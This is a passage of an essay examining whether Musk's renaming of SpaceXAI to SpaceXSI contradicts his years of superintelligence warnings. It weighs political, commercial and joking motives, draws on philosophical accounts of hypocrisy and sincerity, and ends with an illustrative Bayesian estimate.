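Refusing to use a new name can also have consequences. The Associated Press kept using "Gulf of Mexico", and in February 2025 the White House began barring its reporters from the Oval Office and Air Force One. A judge ruled for the news agency in April, but in June an appeals court let most of the restrictions continue while it considered the case.

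The comparison with oil executives who say "Gulf of America" fails in three ways. Most importantly, "Super Intelligence" sounds like a claim about how clever a product is, while the gulf's name makes no claim about the water. The company's name therefore muddles the warnings about superintelligence that Musk has given since 2014, a problem the oil executives did not have.

The government also keeps the official list of American place names, which mapmakers normally follow, but companies have no such list to follow when they name their software. And the oil executives changed how they referred to a place, while Musk renamed his own business. It's hard to think of an oil company that put "Gulf of America" in its name to please the president.

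### Why politics may not be the main reason

Musk had little to lose from the rename, since SpaceXAI had been the unit's formal name for only about three months. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order* that SpaceXSI will be the unit's third name of the year if the change goes through. Musk clearly doesn't mind changing names, and he may have decided on this one because a stranger on X made him laugh.

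The rename costs little, so even a tiny political benefit could motivate it. Suppose that using Trump's term reduces by one percentage point the chance that SpaceX loses half of its $3.7 billion in federal revenue in a given year. That percentage is invented for illustration, but one percent of the $1.85 billion at risk is $18.5 million in expected revenue. New signs and a new logo should cost less than that, so a businessman might flatter a president without thinking very hard about it.

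Musk also has a long record of defying Trump. In January 2025, within a day of Trump announcing a $500 billion data-centre project led by OpenAI and its partners, Musk wrote that they didn't have the money. The quarrel over the spending bill followed that June. In October 2025, when Sean Duffy, Trump's acting head of NASA, said he would open SpaceX's Moon contract to rivals, Musk called him "Sean Dummy". In September 2026, Musk backed Amodei's call for slower development, an idea that Trump soon called a "sick conspiracy".

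Musk is evidently willing to annoy the president, mostly over things he cares about, such as his business, a rival or the national debt. Because he often disagrees with Trump about important things, he has more reason to agree with him about a word. Agreeing about the word hasn't stopped Musk from alarming people. Trump wanted a name that made the technology sound less like a hoax and more like a success, but two months after adopting it, Musk talked on a podcast about a "super superintelligence" that might destroy us all.

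## What a name can show about a person's beliefs

A company's name is good evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be unlikely to choose the name. TechSpot compared Musk with Mark Zuckerberg, who renamed Facebook's parent company Meta in 2021 because he thought people would soon spend much of their time in the metaverse, a virtual world. That name was good evidence of Zuckerberg's belief, since he gave up a famous corporate name and spent tens of billions of dollars on the idea.

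The rename to SpaceXSI changed only one letter, and Musk might have agreed to it whether or not he still feared superintelligence. It is therefore weak evidence that he has stopped believing his warnings.

### Inconsistency, change of mind, insincerity and hypocrisy

Someone who complains that the new name doesn't fit the warnings could mean any of four things, and each needs different evidence.

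Two statements are inconsistent if they can't both be true. "Superintelligence could kill everyone" and "my company is building superintelligence" can both be true. Philosophers also call it inconsistent to pursue aims that can't all succeed. Musk would be inconsistent in this sense if he were trying to build superintelligence and also trying to make sure that nobody ever did. He came closest in March 2023, when he signed a letter calling for a pause about two weeks after founding xAI. But the letter asked every laboratory to stop at once, and a person can want all of them to stop while continuing to build until they do.

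In July 2026 Musk expected AI to surpass all of humanity in about five years, and in October he wrote that SpaceX "is a super intelligence company". These remarks look contradictory, but they are consistent if he meant the federal label. They are also consistent if he meant that SpaceX is trying to build superintelligence, just as a company can be called a fusion company before it has a working reactor.

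Landymore (2026) made a different complaint in August. In *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, he argued that nobody can follow Musk's reason for needing to build powerful AI before others do. If Landymore is right, Musk has a bad argument for building AI, but it needn't contradict anything else he believes.

Changing your mind isn't a fault in itself. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015) that rationality requires a person's beliefs to fit together at any one time, not from one year to the next. To show that Musk has changed his mind about the danger, critics would need to find him denying something he used to assert, and so far he has only become vaguer about the odds. He has changed his mind about whether anyone should stop superintelligence, but he said so in July, three months before the rename.

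Bernard Williams (2002) described sincerity in *Truth and Truthfulness* as a disposition to make sure that your assertions express what you believe. Musk could be insincere because he doesn't believe his warnings or because he doesn't believe that SI is "better". If he was flattering the president, only the second would follow, and his warnings could still be sincere.

Harry Frankfurt's essay *On Bullshit* (1986) describes a third possibility, the bullshitter, who doesn't care whether what he says is true, unlike a liar, who cares enough to hide the truth. Musk's posts that Sunday fit this description better than lying, because he showed no sign of having asked whether Grok deserved the term.

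Philosophers disagree about what hypocrisy is. Gilbert Ryle wrote in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that hypocrites try to appear to act from a motive other than their real one. Musk would be a hypocrite in this sense if he said he was building AI to make it safer but really wanted money or power. The trial evidence that he sought control of OpenAI partly supports that charge, though he may have wanted control partly because he trusted nobody else to be careful.

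R. Jay Wallace's *Hypocrisy, Moral Address, and the Equal Standing of Persons* (2010) focuses more on blame. He describes hypocrites as people who criticise others for faults they share and won't examine themselves in the same way. This fits Musk's complaint in court about profit-making AI companies fairly well, since he was running one himself. The account has little to do with the rename, since Musk isn't known to have criticised anyone for using the word "superintelligence".

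The psychology paper *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and Rand, 2017) found that people take condemnation of a bad act as a sign that the speaker doesn't do it. Participants judged hypocrites harshly for giving this false impression, but did not think badly of "honest hypocrites", who admitted to doing what they condemned.

Musk has never hidden that he builds AI, so his warnings don't suggest that he avoids building it. They may suggest that he is unusually careful, which would be false given his company's F in the Future of Life Institute's index. The case for calling him a hypocrite therefore depends much more on his company's safety work than on its name.

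### Why a hypocrite's warning can still be true

If a doctor who smokes tells a patient that smoking causes cancer, the doctor's habit doesn't make the warning false. Rejecting a claim because the speaker doesn't act on it is a fallacy called *tu quoque*, Latin for "you too". Similarly, whether people could control a superintelligence depends on how such systems work, so hypocrisy on Musk's part would not make them any safer.

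A speaker's conduct matters when listeners rely on the speaker's word. Scott Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argues that conduct can be evidence of whether the speaker is sincere or knows the subject. If a doctor who warned against smoking had privileged access to the research and smoked happily, a patient might reasonably wonder about the findings. Someone who fears AI only because Musk does should therefore pay attention to how Musk behaves.

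Few people need to rely on him in this way. Bostrom set out his reasons in a book that anyone can check, and Geoffrey Hinton, who knows far more about AI than Musk does, left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the technology's dangers. If Musk said he had never meant his warnings, the case for existential risk would lose a famous supporter, but nearly all the arguments for it would remain.

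Aikin also points out that hypocrisy can show that advice is hard to follow. If a person fears AI but builds it anyway because his rivals will, that is some evidence that voluntary restraint doesn't work well, and so a reason to want rules that apply to every company.

### How commentators read the rename

Most of the published commentary treats the rename as flattery. Pearl (2026) published *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* about nine hours after Musk's first post. He thought the executives who had met Trump were cornered and probably a little embarrassed. He quoted Steven Levy of Wired, who saw the White House event as a loyalty test and bet that the executives would do as little as they could until the next administration dropped the term.

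Siegler also called the term a "litmus test of fealty". He thought Trump wanted to hear it used as overtly as possible in interviews and product announcements. A company name is an excellent way to pass such a test because people repeat the term whenever they mention the company. Levy's bet was wrong about Musk, who did far more than the minimum.

Pearl also reported a post that is hard to explain as flattery. After writing that SI was better than AI, Musk replied to himself, "It always was", and posted the cover of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, whose subtitle is *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*. Every X post has a number that records when it went up, and the numbers in Pearl's links show that Musk wrote "It always was" about 19 seconds before he agreed to the name SpaceXSI. He was evidently thinking about the older meaning of "superintelligence", or at least the most famous book about it, when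 he accepted the name.

Pearl joked that perhaps Musk was right in a way, because "superintelligence" was always the catchier marketing term. He cited the Oxford English Dictionary, in which the word refers mainly to God's plan or some mysterious order underlying the universe, and agreed that the power of God "has way more juice" than a term for chatbots.

That is about as close as these commentators came to calling Musk consistent. Surprisingly few accused him of betrayal, either. Neither Pearl nor TechSpot mentioned that Musk had spent twelve years warning about superintelligence, perhaps because the quarrel over Trump's vocabulary was more entertaining.

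### Six explanations

Each explanation of the rename predicts something else that we should be able to observe.

| Explanation | What else we would expect | What happened by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| He thinks today's systems deserve the word | He says AI has passed his own thresholds | In July he put the higher one about five years away |
| He is pleasing Trump | He takes up the term when Trump does | He corrected himself beside Trump five days before the rename |
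| He is selling | The name appears on products and in documents for investors | The quarterly accounts say "Super Intelligence", but the chatbot is still Grok |
| He is joking | More jokes, and no follow-through | He joked about "SI slopcore", but the company changed its job ads |
| His fear has faded | He stops warning people | He warned them again in October and December |
| He still fears it and finds the stronger word fitting | He connects the new name with danger | He posted the cover of Bostrom's book |

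Musk's "It always was" counts against the first explanation. If SI was already the better name in 2014, when AI systems could barely describe a photograph, recent progress can't be the reason. He did write "We are in the Singularity" in July, but he was discussing OpenAI's models, not Grok. Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’* objected in its headline that calling AI superintelligence doesn't make it accurate. Siegler would also keep the word for something beyond human intelligence. Musk may well agree with both about the technology and simply prefer the name.

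The best explanation of the timing is that Musk wanted to please Trump. Nobody forced him to change the name, and as Stanciuc noted, courts limit how far the government can pressure companies. A better test will come in January 2029, when Trump's term ends. If Musk chose the name only to please him, he should then lose interest in it. The book cover Musk posted weakens this explanation, because Trump wants the technology to sound less frightening and the book has "Dangers" in its subtitle.

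The simplest commercial explanation is that the name helps to attract investors and recruits, which it might do slightly. Another is based on a broader worry that Lawler described among technology leaders, that public anger about AI and data centres will hold the industry back. SpaceX has good reason to share this worry, because it now earns much of its AI revenue by renting out data centres. The A.V. Club's *What's behind Hollywood's—and Trump's—obsession with making AI "super"* (2026) argued that the new term is meant to distract people from AI's "very human problems". Musk's company has some of those, including the lawsuits over sexualised images, but he isn't known to have answered any of them by talking about SI.

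A more cynical interpretation is that the warnings are advertising too. A product that might end the world must be very powerful, so a warning can impress customers as well as frighten them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) criticised technology "prophets" for presenting a godlike AI as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep everyone safe from it. Musk's reasons for founding xAI sound similar.

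Musk began his warnings nine years before he had an AI company to promote, and SpaceX left them out of the document it used to sell shares. Both facts suggest that the warnings weren't mainly a sales pitch. He may have learned later that they were good for business, which would give him a reason to repeat them but wouldn't show that he had stopped believing them.

Musk probably chose the name partly as a joke. Judging by the ID numbers of his posts, he began writing about SI at about 4:40 a.m. Eastern time and took 23 minutes to accept the stranger's suggestion. Siegler wondered whether Musk wanted the name only to make an "SXSI" joke, presumably a play on SXSW, the South by Southwest festival.

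A joke doesn't explain why SpaceX put "Super Intelligence" in its accounts 16 days later. But Musk's jokes have become serious before. DOGE, the initials of the Department of Government Efficiency, comes from an internet meme about a dog, and the department cut jobs.

Musk seems to feel calmer about AI than he did in 2014, but he may still believe it is as dangerous. People can become calm about a danger without thinking it has shrunk, as they often do about their own deaths. The News International's *Musk says 'enjoy the ride' on AI, hours before control crisis* (2026) contrasted his "philosophical acceptance" with signs that companies were struggling to control their models. He already sounded fatalistic in 2018.

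Musk also still wanted to do something about the risk in July, when he proposed regular calls between AI companies. According to *Elon Musk on AI* (SmokingJoe, 2026), a forum summary of his interview with The Economist, he wanted the calls despite his personal grievances against Sam Altman, whose company had beaten him in court two months earlier. He would have little reason to want regular calls with Altman if he had stopped worrying.

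The sixth explanation is that Musk still fears superintelligence and thinks the stronger word suits it. The book cover supports this, as does his use of the term for a danger twelve years before Trump's order. He also used the new two-word form for a threat on 19 October, when he wrote about "super persuasive super intelligences". But he added no warning to the cover, and if he had chosen the name as a warning, he is unlikely to have boasted the same day that SpaceX is a super intelligence company. The job ads don't mention any danger either. He probably liked the word, and his fear didn't affect the choice.

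Most of these explanations can be true together. Musk had liked the word for years, Trump made it useful, and a stranger proposed a name that amused him early one morning. His staff then had their own reasons to use it, first of all that he runs the company and owns much of it. Only the last two explanations conflict directly, and they could both be partly true if Musk is less afraid than he used to be but still believes much the same things.

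### How far the rename should change anyone's mind

Bayes' rule bases the effect a piece of evidence should have on a belief on how likely the evidence would be if the belief were true, compared with if it were false. The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody can measure these probabilities for Musk.

Suppose you were 70% sure before October that Musk still believed his warnings. Out of 100 possible Musks, 70 would then be worried about superintelligence and 30 would not. Suppose also that an unworried Musk would rename the company with a probability of 0.6, and a worried one with a probability of 0.5. Then 18 of the unworried Musks and 35 of the worried ones would rename it. Of those 53, 35 are worried, or about 66%, so your confidence would fall by only about four points.

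Now suppose a worried Musk would choose the name with a probability of only 0.1. Then 7 of the 70 worried Musks choose it, along with the same 18 unworried ones. Of those 25, 7 are worried, so your confidence that he is worried falls to 28%.

If *x* is the probability that a worried Musk would rename the company, the new level of confidence that he is worried is 0.7*x* / (0.7*x* + 0.3 × 0.6). The whole table uses a starting confidence of 70% and a 0.6 probability that an unworried Musk would rename the company.

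| Probability that a worried Musk would rename | Confidence afterwards that he is worried |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 28% |
| 0.26 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.8 | 76% |

People who see the rename as proof that Musk no longer means his warnings must think a worried Musk would have been very unlikely to choose this name. People who shrug at it think he would have been about as likely to choose it as an unworried Musk. Both probabilities were surely much lower than the figures above, since hardly anyone would have predicted this name in September, but only their ratio affects the result, so 0.05 and 0.06 also give 66%.

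For most people who fear superintelligence, a 0.1 probability of choosing such a name might even be too high. Someone who worries about nuclear war is unlikely to name a company after a warhead. But since his first warnings in 2014, Musk had helped to found OpenAI and had run xAI and SpaceXAI, all of which have "AI" in their names. He had also gone much further than naming by training frontier models and building Colossus. If his worries didn't stop him from doing any of that, they probably wouldn't have stopped him from changing "AI" to "SI", so 0.5 is much more plausible for him than 0.1.

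A sceptic could argue that a man who built all this was never very worried. That is a fair reason to start below 70%, since the building was public knowledge before the rename. If the sceptic starts at 40% and uses the figures of 0.5 and 0.6, the rename lowers the estimate to about 36%, again a drop of only four points.

Musk's statements since October should count for more. By December he was running a listed company and had publicly adopted the president's cheerful name for AI, so he had good reasons to keep quiet about extinction. If a worried Musk was twice as likely as an unworried one to say on a podcast that superintelligence might destroy nearly all of us, that remark alone would raise the 66% to about 80%.
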